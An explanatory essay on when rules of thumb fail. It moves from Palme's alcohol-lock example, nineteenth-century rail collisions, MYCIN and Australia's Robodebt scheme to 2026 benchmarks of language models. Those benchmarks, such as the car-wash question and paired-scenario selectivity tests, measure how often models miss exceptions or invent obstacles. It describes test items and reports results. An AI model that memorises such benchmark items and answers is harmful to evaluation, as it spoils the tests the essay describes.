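# Are humans or computers safer at applying rules of thumb? Noticing absurd results and overriding automated decisions

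## What does it mean for a rule of thumb to fail?

A rule of thumb, or heuristic, is a simple rule that gives a good answer in most cases but is not guaranteed to do so in every case. Doctors, drivers and railway crews have long used such rules, and programmers have written many into software. Following a rule in a case it does not fit can do harm, so using one safely depends on a person or device recognizing such cases in time. Whether people or computers do this better is an old dispute in computing, and the answer affects when a person should be able to override a machine's decision.

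The Swedish computer scientist Jacob Palme (1997), in *Can Computers Decide what is Right and Wrong?*, argues the case for people using the example of an alcohol lock, which keeps a car from starting if the alcohol in the driver's breath is above a set limit. He imagines a couple, John and Mary, at a remote summer cottage when John has a heart attack. Only Mary can drive to the hospital, and she has drunk a little too much. The cottage has no telephone, and their mobile phone has no signal. John dies because the lock won't let the car start.

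Palme accepts that alcohol locks may be worth having in spite of John's case. Some models have an override button that lets the car start, but the driver must later report and explain the reason or lose their licence. Palme also suggests that a driver could contact SOS Alarm, the Swedish emergency service, which would send a code to release the lock. A person would then make the final decision, but this would not have saved John, whose cottage is out of reach of any telephone network.

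### What a rule loses when it becomes a program

Palme (2010), in *Can Computers Decide What Is Legal and Illegal?*, describes laws and regulations as a way for people who know a task well to pass on what usually works to people who know it less well. The writers cannot foresee everything, so they depend on readers to recognise cases they did not have in mind. Palme gives the example of a pedestrian who steps out against a red light to pull a child from the path of a car. The pedestrian has broken the rule, but in Palme's view no court would convict. Paper forms also leave room for exceptions, because someone for whom neither "yes" nor "no" is true can write an explanation next to the boxes, and a clerk will read it.

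Once a programmer has turned a rule of thumb into a condition that software checks, there is usually no longer anyone present who could decide not to apply it, even if the wording is identical.

One objection is that the programmers made the decision, not the lock, and that they may have weighed the rare bad outcome against all the drunk driving the device prevents. Palme regards this as a dispute about wording and is content to say that the computer made a "ruling". The objection also doesn't solve the problem, because the programmers decided months or years before John fell ill and knew nothing about him. Another objection, which Palme encountered at a meeting of the computing society ACM, is that the programmers should have allowed for heart attacks. Palme answers that each added condition makes a program more complicated and can introduce wrong rulings of its own, a problem conventional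 software has had for decades.

Palme cites the work-to-rule strike, also called an Italian strike, as evidence that people constantly use their discretion. The strikers keep working but follow every regulation to the letter. Many businesses then slow down badly or come to a standstill, even though the rules may be good ones. If following every rule stops the work, ordinary work must depend on employees setting some rules aside.

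This inference is fair, but narrower than Palme needs. Palme names no particular strike and gives no figures, and strikers have every reason to pick the most obstructive reading of each regulation. A strike also measures speed, so it can show that skipping rules saves time but not that the skipped rules were unnecessary, since the accident that a rule prevents may be years away. On safety, the design researcher Donald Norman writes in the notes to *Being Analog*, an essay from the late 1990s, that the Navy's accident rate would very likely go up if it kept strictly to formal procedure and rank. He bases this on Edwin Hutchins's study of how navigation crews on ships train and catch one another's errors. His opinion rests on close observation rather than a measured rate, but it does suggest that departures from procedure sometimes protect people as well as save time.

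Palme makes one exception, for "certain security rules" where enforcement has to make up for human weakness. People tend to stop doing things whose only use is to prevent a rare event. A pilot leaves out an item on the pre-flight checklist, or a night watchman stops visiting a part of the building that is always empty. Palme does not quite say why this happens, but another of the 2010 examples helps to explain it. A biscuit recipe calls for adding the ingredients in a certain order, but Palme adds them all at once and finds the biscuits just as good. The watchman has learned to skip part of the building in much the same way. Palme, however, tastes the result of every shortcut. The watchman may take a year of quiet nights as proof that the visits are unnecessary, but learns almost nothing from each one, because that part of the building would probably have been quiet anyway.

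Employers have watchmen turn a key at fixed points on their rounds to record each visit. A watchman who hears a break-in elsewhere can still leave the route and run towards the noise.

### Two errors and their costs

The heart attack and the empty corridor are examples of opposite mistakes, and it helps to have fixed names for them. An exception is a case in which following the rule defeats the purpose the rule was made for. A missed exception is the error of following the rule in a case where somebody should have set it aside. A false exception is the error of setting the rule aside in a case where it was right. An override is a person's decision to set aside what an automated system decided or recommended, and it may be either a correct response to an exception or a false exception. For the alcohol lock the possibilities are these:

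| | The rule is followed | The rule is set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Correct: a drunk driver stays off the road | False exception: a drunk driver decides that the trip is urgent, and drives |
| Exception | Missed exception: Mary cannot drive, and John dies | Correct: Mary drives John to the hospital |

The definition of an exception is stricter than everyday usage. If following a rule is tedious but does not defeat the rule's purpose, the case is not an exception. Many of the regulations that halt a business during a work-to-rule strike are probably just tedious. The definition also assumes that people know what a rule is for, and they often do not, particularly when whoever wrote it left the organisation long ago.

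Whether a way of applying a rule is safe depends on how harmful its errors are as well as how often they happen. A pre-flight check finds nothing wrong on most flights, so a pilot who skips it usually comes to no harm. The check is still worth doing because it takes minutes and occasionally finds a fault that could bring down the aircraft. A person who sets rules aside only when "it will probably be fine" may therefore be right nearly every time and still be dangerous.

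With the alcohol lock, both errors can kill. John dies because the lock makes no exception for his emergency, but a stranger may die if it makes an exception it shouldn't. Palme's story names the person the lock harms, while the people it saves never learn that they were in danger. This makes the example persuasive but doesn't show that it is typical, and Palme doesn't estimate how many blocked drivers are on their way to a hospital. Palme also doesn't discuss the fact that Mary, who must judge whether the emergency justifies the drive and whether she is fit to make it, has been drinking. The limit is fixed partly because people who have been drinking are poor judges of their own driving.

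### Blocking an action or reporting it

In the 2010 paper, Palme describes two ways to build the same rule into a car. A "stopper" keeps the engine from starting. A "reporter" lets the driver drive but records the violation, and a human judge later decides whether the circumstances excused it. Manufacturers have built alcohol locks of both types. Palme thinks the reporter may often be the better design, but grants that there may be cases where a computer should simply stop illegal behaviour.

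Choosing between them largely means choosing which error to risk. A stopper that works as intended prevents drunk drivers from making false exceptions, but it also turns every real emergency into a missed exception. A reporter lets Mary drive, but it also lets everyone drive who merely believes they have a good reason, restrained only by the prospect of explaining themselves to a judge. That prospect has least effect on drivers who are too drunk to think ahead, and punishing a driver for killing a pedestrian doesn't undo the death. It can also deter people with good reasons. If Mary expects a judge who won't listen, she may hesitate while John gets worse.

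Some designs fall between blocking an action and only reporting it. A lock with an override button blocks by default and only reports once the driver presses the button, so the driver at least has to stop and choose. A warning is gentler still. Palme suggests that calendar software point out a clash between two meetings and let the users sort it out, since they know which meeting matters more.

How much blocking makes sense therefore depends on how much harm a wrongly allowed exception would do and whether anyone could undo it. Palme's university had an administrative system that would not support students who wanted to begin their thesis before passing most of their courses, although an early start was often useful. Palme wanted the tutor to decide. The argument is strong in that case because a student who starts too soon can go back to the coursework. Blocking is most justified when the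 harm would be immediate and permanent and the person at the controls is badly placed to judge. Drunk driving usually meets these conditions, which makes Palme's example a hard case.

### People who follow the rule anyway

In Palme's examples, a person notices an exception that a machine misses. But in railway history, people have followed a rule with disastrous results when no computer was involved.

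On 17 July 1856, the North Pennsylvania Railroad ran an excursion train out of Philadelphia carrying about 1,100 people, most of them Sunday-school children going to a picnic. The line had a single track, and a regular train was waiting at a station further along to travel the other way. The railroad's rule of thumb for delays was that a train waiting for one from the opposite direction had to allow it an extra fifteen minutes before proceeding. The regular train was due to leave at 6:15. The excursion train was due at 6:00 but was running more than twenty minutes late.

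On one reconstruction, the fault was that the rule didn't specify when the fifteen minutes began. The excursion's conductor counted from the other train's departure time and believed he had until half past six. The regular train's conductor counted from the excursion's arrival time and pulled out at a quarter past six. The trains collided on a blind curve three minutes later. Each man had obeyed the rule as he understood it. But the rule was meant to keep two trains from meeting on one track, and leaving the station while a crowded train was overdue somewhere ahead defeated that purpose.

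Sources disagree about whether the waiting crew could have known that the excursion was running late. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Train Derailments and Collisions* says they had no way of knowing, but other accounts mention a telegraph that the conductor did not use. The death toll is also disputed. The encyclopedia gives fifty-nine, while a compilation of reference works, *1856 — July 17, Trains Collide, N. PA Railroad, Camp Hill/Ft. Washington*, lists figures from 39 to more than 79 and settles on 66 or 67. The compilation also quotes conflicting accounts of the collision. A newspaper reported a week later that the regular train had not waited for the excursion, while Edgar Haine's 1993 book on railroad wrecks says it waited about forty minutes. If either is right, the fifteen-minute rule was not why the train left when it did. Charles Francis Adams, Jr., in an 1879 book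 that the compilation quotes at length, thought that the excursion's conductor had misjudged his chance of reaching the next station in time, but placed the real responsibility on companies that ran single-track lines without the telegraph. He also recalled a Massachusetts superintendent who distrusted the telegraph and preferred timetables and running rules "from which no deviations would be allowed".

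There is less doubt about what the crew knew in an accident at Burlington, New Jersey, eleven months earlier. A conductor waiting for an express coming the other way on the same track learned that it was still about twenty minutes away, but he left after waiting only ten minutes past his departure time, as the company's regulations provided. When the two trains met, one backed up to avoid a collision, hit a horse-drawn carriage and derailed, killing twenty-four people. No device forced the conductor to follow the regulation, and he followed it despite knowing the fact that made his case an exception.

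These accidents are consistent with Palme's claim, which is that people can make exceptions, not that they always will. But they show that someone must first have the relevant fact, connect it with the purpose of the rule, and feel free to act on it. This is easy for a driver who sees a child in the road, but harder for a train crew when an overdue train is hidden beyond a curve. Some railways responded by making the rule stricter instead of asking crews to use better judgement. If another train was due, a crew had to wait until it arrived or until they received a written or telegraphed order to leave. Crews would sometimes wait needlessly under such a rule, but that does far less harm than a collision.

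Norman describes people's decisions as flexible, because they take special circumstances into account, and machines' decisions as consistent, because they rest on numbers stripped of context. His answer to which we should prefer is "Neither: we need both." That leaves open how to divide the work. Whether a person or a machine notices exceptions better is a separate question from which should have the last word when they disagree. The one that notices exceptions better isn't necessarily the one to trust with the final decision. Mary, for example, sees at once that John needs a hospital, but she is also a driver who has been drinking.

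## Why do conventional programs follow rules into absurd results?

A conventional program, unlike a language model trained on text, follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance. It stores certain facts in fields such as "date of birth" or "annual income", tests the fields against conditions, and carries out the action assigned to the conditions that hold. A fact without a field cannot affect the outcome. The alcohol lock, for instance, measures breath and has no input for a heart attack. The program also contains no statement of the rule's purpose, which may survive in a design document or a programmer's memory, so the program cannot check a result against that purpose.

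Programmers write plausibility checks, such as one that rejects an age of 200. But each check is another condition, and it catches only the absurdities that someone anticipated.

### A filter, a door and a medical adviser

Palme describes how a filter meant to keep pornography out of messages damaged a piece of computer code. One line of the code ended with a comment containing the word "menu". The next began with "#define", an instruction that gives a name to a value. The last two letters of "menu" and the first two of "define" spell "nude". The filter evidently ignored the punctuation and line break between them, perhaps to catch people who space out a forbidden word. It deleted the four letters and left "me" and "# fine", which is not a valid instruction.

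The details are a little uncertain, because Palme tells the story once as a message between friends and once, in the 1997 essay, as a download spoiled by a product called Cybersitter. Filters of this type also blocked pages about Middlesex and breast cancer. Their makers cared about what a text meant, but the software could only check its letters, as a rule of thumb for the meaning. A person looking at the damaged code would have seen at once that it contained nothing indecent. Some makers instead allowed only sites on an approved list, but they could not keep up with the web, so the list left out most of it.

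Palme saw the keycard failure at a workplace where locked doors divided the building into zones and staff opened each door with a card. Someone opened a door, dropped the card and bent down to pick it up, and the door closed and locked before they had gone through. When they put the card in again, the door stayed locked. The system had recorded the cardholder as already in the next zone, so it treated a second request from the old side as a sign of a forged or misused card. It could detect that the door had opened but not whether anyone had walked through, and its programmers had assumed that if the door opened, the cardholder went through.

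The American computer scientist John McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, described this kind of gap more exactly using MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. MYCIN prompted users for symptoms, laboratory results and suspected bacteria, matched the answers against its rules and recommended antibiotics. McCarthy examined its ontology, the set of things its variables can stand for, which in effect limits what the program can have information about. The ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death.

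If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but McCarthy thought the patient would most likely die long before then, because the diarrhoea also needs treatment. The program's only standard was whether the drug suited the organism, and the recommendation met it. The program had no variable for the patient's death, so no rule could have flagged it.

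MYCIN was safer when a user entered the name of an organism it didn't recognize. Researchers came to understand the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was complete, so the program answered "unrecognized response" when a user entered its name. A physician who gets that answer knows to look elsewhere. Entering cholera, however, produced an ordinary-looking recommendation, with no sign that the case was outside the program's competence.

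Despite this failure, McCarthy reports that MYCIN scored better in its intended use than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease. He also expected a physician to notice that the cholera patient needed more than an antibiotic. MYCIN could do without common sense as long as its user had some, so the patient's safety depended on a person reviewing the recommendation before treatment. The Australian government set out to remove this kind of human review when it automated the recovery of welfare debts.

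### How Robodebt turned yearly income into debts

The Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, examined how it came about and made 57 recommendations. In her overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints in full, Holmes explains both the scheme and the procedure it replaced.

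For years the Department of Human Services had compared the income that welfare recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office, and had treated a discrepancy as a reason to look more closely. Compliance officers read about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted each recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to supply exact pay details. The department could claim a debt only after these checks.

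Under Robodebt, the department sent recipients a letter telling them to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they did not reply, could not explain it or confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given. This was often the whole tax year, so each fortnight was assigned one twenty-sixth of the total. For each fortnight in which the average exceeded what the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment and raised a debt. The department could add a penalty of ten per cent.

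Suppose a person is out of work for half the year, receives benefits for those 13 fortnights and truthfully declares no income. The person then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 in each of the other 13 fortnights. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The system divides this by 26 and assigns A$1,000 of income to every fortnight, including the 13 without work.

In an invented example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, so an income of A$1,000 reduces it to A$50. A person who owes nothing therefore appears to have been overpaid by A$450 on 13 occasions, which makes a debt of A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty.

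Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight would have the same annual total, so a calculation based only on that total cannot treat both people correctly. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the system would have divided by 13 and got the right answer, but employers did not have to give a period more precise than the tax year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed averaging for the commission, writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that stable earnings are unlikely for many people without standard full-time hours. Averaging is especially likely to be wrong for students, because the academic year and the Australian tax year do not coincide.

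Under Australia's Social Security Act, entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, because the benefits were meant to support people when they had little or no income. Averaging defeated that purpose for recipients with uneven earnings, who were exceptions to the rule of thumb but not rare ones. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, the Department of Human Services' own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount calculated by hand, though that figure includes small differences as well as large ones.

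Averaging had been reasonable when it was used more narrowly. Before Robodebt, officers seldom used it, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been steady. Robodebt applied the same rule without checking whether it suited the case.

The designers left it to recipients to point out the exceptions, yet the 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Some letters went to addresses that people had left years before, or to online accounts they no longer checked. The department deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number to make people respond online. Those who did respond might need payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online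 system, had debts based on averaging.

From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of the software as having "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". If a recipient didn't respond, the program took the only action it had been given for that case.

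### The people who kept the rule in place

People repeatedly noticed the fault, so rigid software does not explain why the scheme lasted four years. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that debts from averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. An official there strongly advised against the proposal in January 2015. By the end of 2016, newspapers had reported many demonstrably wrong debts, and the peak body for community welfare organisations had written to the minister about the inaccuracies.

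Recipients could also challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members set aside a number of debts because an average could not by itself prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department complied with each ruling but went on averaging everyone else's income. It treated the rulings as isolated exceptions rather than evidence against the rule, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. Outside solicitors reached the same view as the tribunal members in a draft advice of August 2018, but nobody finalised the advice or acted on it. The government stopped using averages as the sole basis for debts only in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, concluded that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income.

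Officials defended the rule for most of this time. Two people who developed the idea told the commission that they had seen no conflict with the law, since the department had always used averaging to calculate debts. That was partly true, but staff had used it with safeguards that the new scheme lacked. In 2016 and 2017, the department usually told critics that it averaged only as a "last resort", when the recipient had supplied nothing better. But missing payslips do not make an annual total better evidence of what a person earned in a particular fortnight.

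The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people whom Holmes had referred to it, found serious corrupt conduct by two officials, and cleared the other four. One of the two had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and the other had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, in 2017. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman accepted that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers then cited the report against their critics.

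Averaging could also go wrong without automation. In 2015 the department ran a version of the scheme in which staff handled the cases, and they too relied on the employers' figures to raise debts when recipients failed to respond. Even so, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the royal commission concluded that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. These findings are compatible because officers who apply a bad rule by hand can harm only as many people as they have time for, and an officer with the file open has a chance of seeing that the recipient was out of work until January.

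The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In the June 2026 news agency report *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, Garbutt-Young gives an estimate of about 450,000 people affected. Two mothers whose sons died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices took part in the litigation.

A first class action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. Claimants then sought to reopen it because the royal commission had obtained important evidence that their lawyers had not seen. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that the government will pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Legal and administrative costs bring the total to as much as A$548.5 million. About 125,000 people have registered claims. The law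 firm administering the settlement expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to begin paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) states that the government admitted no liability.

### Would better programmers have added the exceptions?

Many of these faults arise in cases that programmers should have allowed for. Programmers can add an exception if they know about it, the program receives some fact that identifies it, and they can state what should happen instead. For example, a filter can include a list of harmless words that contain "sex", and MYCIN's developers could have written a rule that cholera patients need more than an antibiotic. Some of the experts McCarthy consulted thought MYCIN would be fit for doctors to use if someone kept its database up to date with new tests, drugs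 and diagnoses.

The keycard door illustrates Palme's worry that added conditions bring new errors, which may be harder to find than the old ones. Suppose the programmers let a card reopen the same door within ten seconds of its first use. The person who dropped the card can now get through, but so can a stranger if a cardholder has just handed the card back to them. Preventing that is presumably one reason to track which zone a card is in. The change fixes a missed exception but creates a false one, which is harder to discover because people will complain about being locked out but not about being wrongly let in. A sensor in the doorway would be better, though it would need its own rules for two people walking through together or for a trolley.

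Robodebt offers limited support for Palme. Its programmers had included rules for recipients' varied circumstances, but the system still deleted income that people had declared, counted some earnings twice when employers' names failed to match, and mishandled certain allowances. Holmes attributed some of these difficulties to haste. The department had not tested the screens on users and launched the online system before fixing known problems. Careful testing might have caught many of the errors, so they do not show that added rules must do more harm than good.

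Exceptions in software also need upkeep. Staff could mark a recipient's file to show that the person was vulnerable. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended removing any feature that let such a marker expire automatically, so that staff would speak to the recipient before a marker was removed.

The trouble an added exception causes depends partly on how programmers write it. McCarthy's *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later part of the 1984 lecture, describes circumscription, a logical method that lets a program treat a case as normal unless a statement marks it as abnormal. The program concludes that a bird can fly, while separate statements record that penguins and ostriches cannot. Programmers can add further exceptions, and exceptions to those, without changing any existing statement. This answers part of Palme's worry, because nobody has to rewrite a working rule to qualify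 it. However, the method does not identify missing exceptions. Until somebody adds the statement about penguins, the program concludes that penguins can fly, and that conclusion looks no different from its correct conclusion that sparrows can fly.

McCarthy points out that people have a convention for such cases. A builder asked for a birdcage should put a top on it, and a customer who doesn't want a top because the bird is a penguin is expected to say so. Robodebt similarly assumed that recipients had a steady income and made them responsible for reporting anything else. But the birdcage customer knows what the builder will assume, whereas many Robodebt recipients never saw the letter, and others confirmed their annual total online without any warning that the system would divide it by the number of fortnights.

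Even the best programmer can't work out someone's fortnightly income from an annual total alone. But programmers could easily have written an instruction to pass the file to an officer instead of raising a debt when there was no evidence of steady income, since the department had worked in much the same way for years. Its managers didn't include this step because the savings they had promised the government depended on leaving officers out.

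## Do language models notice when a rule should not apply?

A language model takes in ordinary text rather than a fixed set of fields, so a welfare recipient could tell it about six months without work, just as someone filling in a paper form can write an explanation in the margin. It can also usually explain sensibly what a rule is for, because so much of its training text discusses rules and their purposes. Conventional programs such as MYCIN had neither advantage. But even with both, a language model may still apply a rule where it makes no sense.

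Making an exception to a rule can require either of two abilities. Sometimes the model has to supply an unmentioned fact that makes a rule of thumb inapplicable. At other times, it is given an explicit policy and all the relevant facts, and has to decide whether to depart from the policy. Researchers have tested both abilities and found that models typically make opposite errors on the two.

### The car-wash question

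In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking. Walking short distances is a good rule of thumb, but it doesn't apply here because the car has to be at the car wash.

Wunderlich put the question to more models the same month in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". Over ten tries, 33 never chose it and only five chose it every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite).

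The survey company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5 per cent said "drive". More than a quarter missed the exception, though only seven of the 53 models did better. The people were answering on a screen with nothing at stake. Anyone who really set out on foot would discover the mistake within a minute, whereas a model that gives the wrong advice receives no correction unless the user comes back to report it.

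Some of the right answers came with poor reasons. Perplexity's model Sonar chose "drive" on the single try, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten repeats it gave the same argument but answered "walk" every time. Wunderlich also quotes a reply in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might have to go through an automatic wash but still chose "walk".

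Changing the instructions can help. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question with the distance set at 100 metres, 20 times under each of several conditions. Without special instructions, the model never recommended driving. When Jo told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, it recommended driving 17 times. When Jo instead gave it background facts, including that the car was parked in the driveway, it recommended driving only six times. The model described the task as something to do with the car in all 17 successes, and as something to do with the person in the three failures.

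The improvement mostly disappeared when the instruction was part of a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) found that the same short instruction worked in all 100 trials with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. When it was placed among the 60-odd lines of instructions for an interview-coaching product, it worked in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another. The longer prompt also told the model to lead with specifics, which encouraged it to answer before reasoning. One reply began "Short answer: Walk" and then correctly explained why the car had to be there.

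Jo did not ask a matching question whose right answer was "walk", so the trials can't show whether a model took the car into account or merely became more inclined to recommend driving.

### Weighing the distance against the need for the car

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, looked for that difference by varying the distance. They used seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, so that researchers can read off the exact probability of each answer. Five were from the Qwen family, and the others were GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. For each prompt the researchers calculated

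s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is above zero when the model favours walking and below zero when it favours driving. They did this at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a trip to the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop.

For coffee, the score should fall as the distance grows, since people walk to a nearby café and drive to a distant one. For the car wash, the score should be below zero at every distance. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, the distance would not matter.

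Distance strongly affected the answer in all seven models. The car-wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee curve (correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.97) but was lower by a roughly constant amount. Qwen3-8B is typical. At 10 metres, its score was 13.8 for coffee, or odds of about a million to one in favour of walking, and 5.0 for the car wash, or about 150 to one. It began to favour driving at 1 kilometre for coffee and at 200 metres for the car wash. The need to bring the car counted only as one consideration against the short distance, which outweighed it at 50 metres.

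GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven to favour driving in all six wordings of the car-wash question. Its curve sloped like the others, but its preference for walking was weak even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away (a score of 0.9), so a modest shift was enough to make it favour driving. It did much worse in Wunderlich's test, which worded the question differently and asked for a reason. There it chose "drive" once in ten tries.

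The sweeps covered few models and none of the largest commercial ones. Questions about filling a tank and replacing a flat tyre gave curves similar to those for the car wash question. But when the researchers varied the price at a cheaper shop that could not do the job, or the distance someone would have to carry a heavy purchase, most models gave the right answer at every value. The car wash question is therefore harder than many similar questions.

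### Testing for both kinds of error

Li and colleagues wrote a 500-prompt test to find out how common such failures are, using everyday questions on topics such as shopping, travel and work. Each scenario had a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, and most had an unstated fact that ruled out the tempting choice. For example, an object had to be present, a tool could not do the job, or a shop was closed or did not offer the service.

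Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each prompt ten times. When a prompt contained an exception, they found it 84.2 per cent of the time on average. They did worst, at 61.5 per cent, when an object had to be present, as at the car wash. On the other kinds of hidden fact, they averaged between 82 and 93 per cent. A stronger cue made the exception easier to miss, and in 19 scenarios that each came in three versions, accuracy fell from 84.3 per cent with a weak cue to 70.0 per cent with a strong one.

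These figures measure missed exceptions, but a model can avoid those without noticing that a rule should not apply. One that always recommends driving will pass every question of the car-wash type. It fails only when asked whether to drive 50 metres to buy a gift card at the car wash counter, where the usual rule of thumb is right and driving is a false exception. The 500 prompts included such rewritten scenarios, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on them. However, the rewrites differed from the originals by about ten words on average, so wording changes other than the hidden fact might have affected the answers.

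The researchers therefore built 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a very small edit. One pair depends on the fact that a couch is far too heavy to carry. Changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the obstacle and reverses the choice that people prefer. For each pair, pA is the probability that a model takes the obstacle into account when it is present, and pR is the probability that it makes the same choice after the edit has removed it. Selectivity is the difference:

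S = pA − pR.

If a model allows for a heavy load in all seven tries with the couch and in two of seven with the lamp, pA is 1, pR is about 0.29, and its selectivity, S, is about 0.71. A model that treats every object as a couch has a pA and a pR of 1, so its selectivity is 0. S equals 1 minus the sum of the rates of missed exceptions (1 − pA) and false exceptions (pR).

Ten models answered the pairs in July 2026. The last row gives the results for the people who checked the scenarios:

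| | Missed exceptions | False exceptions | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1% | 12% | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 12% | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 17% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 18% | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1% | 19% | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 23% | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10% | 25% | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | 24% | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 31% | 0.610 |
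| Llama 4 Scout | 20% | 39% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 4% | 10% | 0.867 |

All ten models made false exceptions more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 found every exception, but in nearly a fifth of the ordinary cases it allowed for an obstacle that wasn't there. The main error here was therefore making too many exceptions, whereas the usual complaint is that machines apply rules too rigidly. The pattern reversed on questions of the car-wash type, where an object has to be present: the models missed 27 per cent of the exceptions and made false ones in 19 per cent of the ordinary cases. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they said "drive" only 46 per cent of the time on average.

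Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly more so. Li and colleagues point out that the human score is optimistic because they used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. They included a scenario only if at least four of its five raters agreed on the answer to each version. For people, pA therefore had to be at least 0.8 and pR at most 0.2, so the human score could not be below 0.6, while the models' scores had no such minimum. The margins of error for the four best models also include the human score, so the study does not show that people are better than those four at noticing this kind of exception.

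Selectivity also gives both errors equal weight, although their consequences differ. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while someone who walks to have the car washed has to go home for the car. A model that tends towards the careful choice may therefore serve its users quite well, and the human raters had the same tendency. But this tendency is a poor substitute for noticing when a rule should not apply, because it helps only as long as false exceptions do little harm.

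Results on the pairs also cast doubt on improving models by changing their instructions. The researchers tried three general instructions on four models: think step by step, list the conditions that must hold, or break the goal into parts. Only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved results, and the gain was small (0.041 for DeepSeek R1 when told to break the goal into parts). Another instruction, to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable, raised DeepSeek R1's false exceptions by 31 percentage points but hardly affected its missed ones, so a test for missed exceptions alone would not have detected the harm.

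A language model can make the same mistake when it marks other models' answers. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a marking guide that described the hidden fact. In the versions where that fact no longer applied, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It made no errors when the guide gave only the question and the correct answer.

### Recognizing a problem and acting on it

When a model misses an exception, it may lack the relevant knowledge or fail to use it. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) investigates which happens in two open-weight models. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether an unstated fact applied to a prompt. The probes were right at least 88 per cent of the time. The researchers then copied the internal activity from a prompt that stated the fact into a run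 where the model had to infer it. This moved Qwen3-14B strongly towards the right answer but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B.

The result suggests that the information can be present in a model without affecting its answer. But the two versions of a scenario also differ in wording, so a probe may detect the wording instead of the fact. Studies of what models write give more direct evidence.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave 12 models 1,145 tasks that cannot be carried out but contain plenty of numbers that invite a calculation. One type involves carrying water in a slotted spoon, and another refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. An assistant's usual rule of thumb is to do what the user asks, but here the right response is to point out the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8 per cent of tasks. GPT-5.5 managed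 45.5 per cent and MiniMax-M2.7 only 8.8 per cent.

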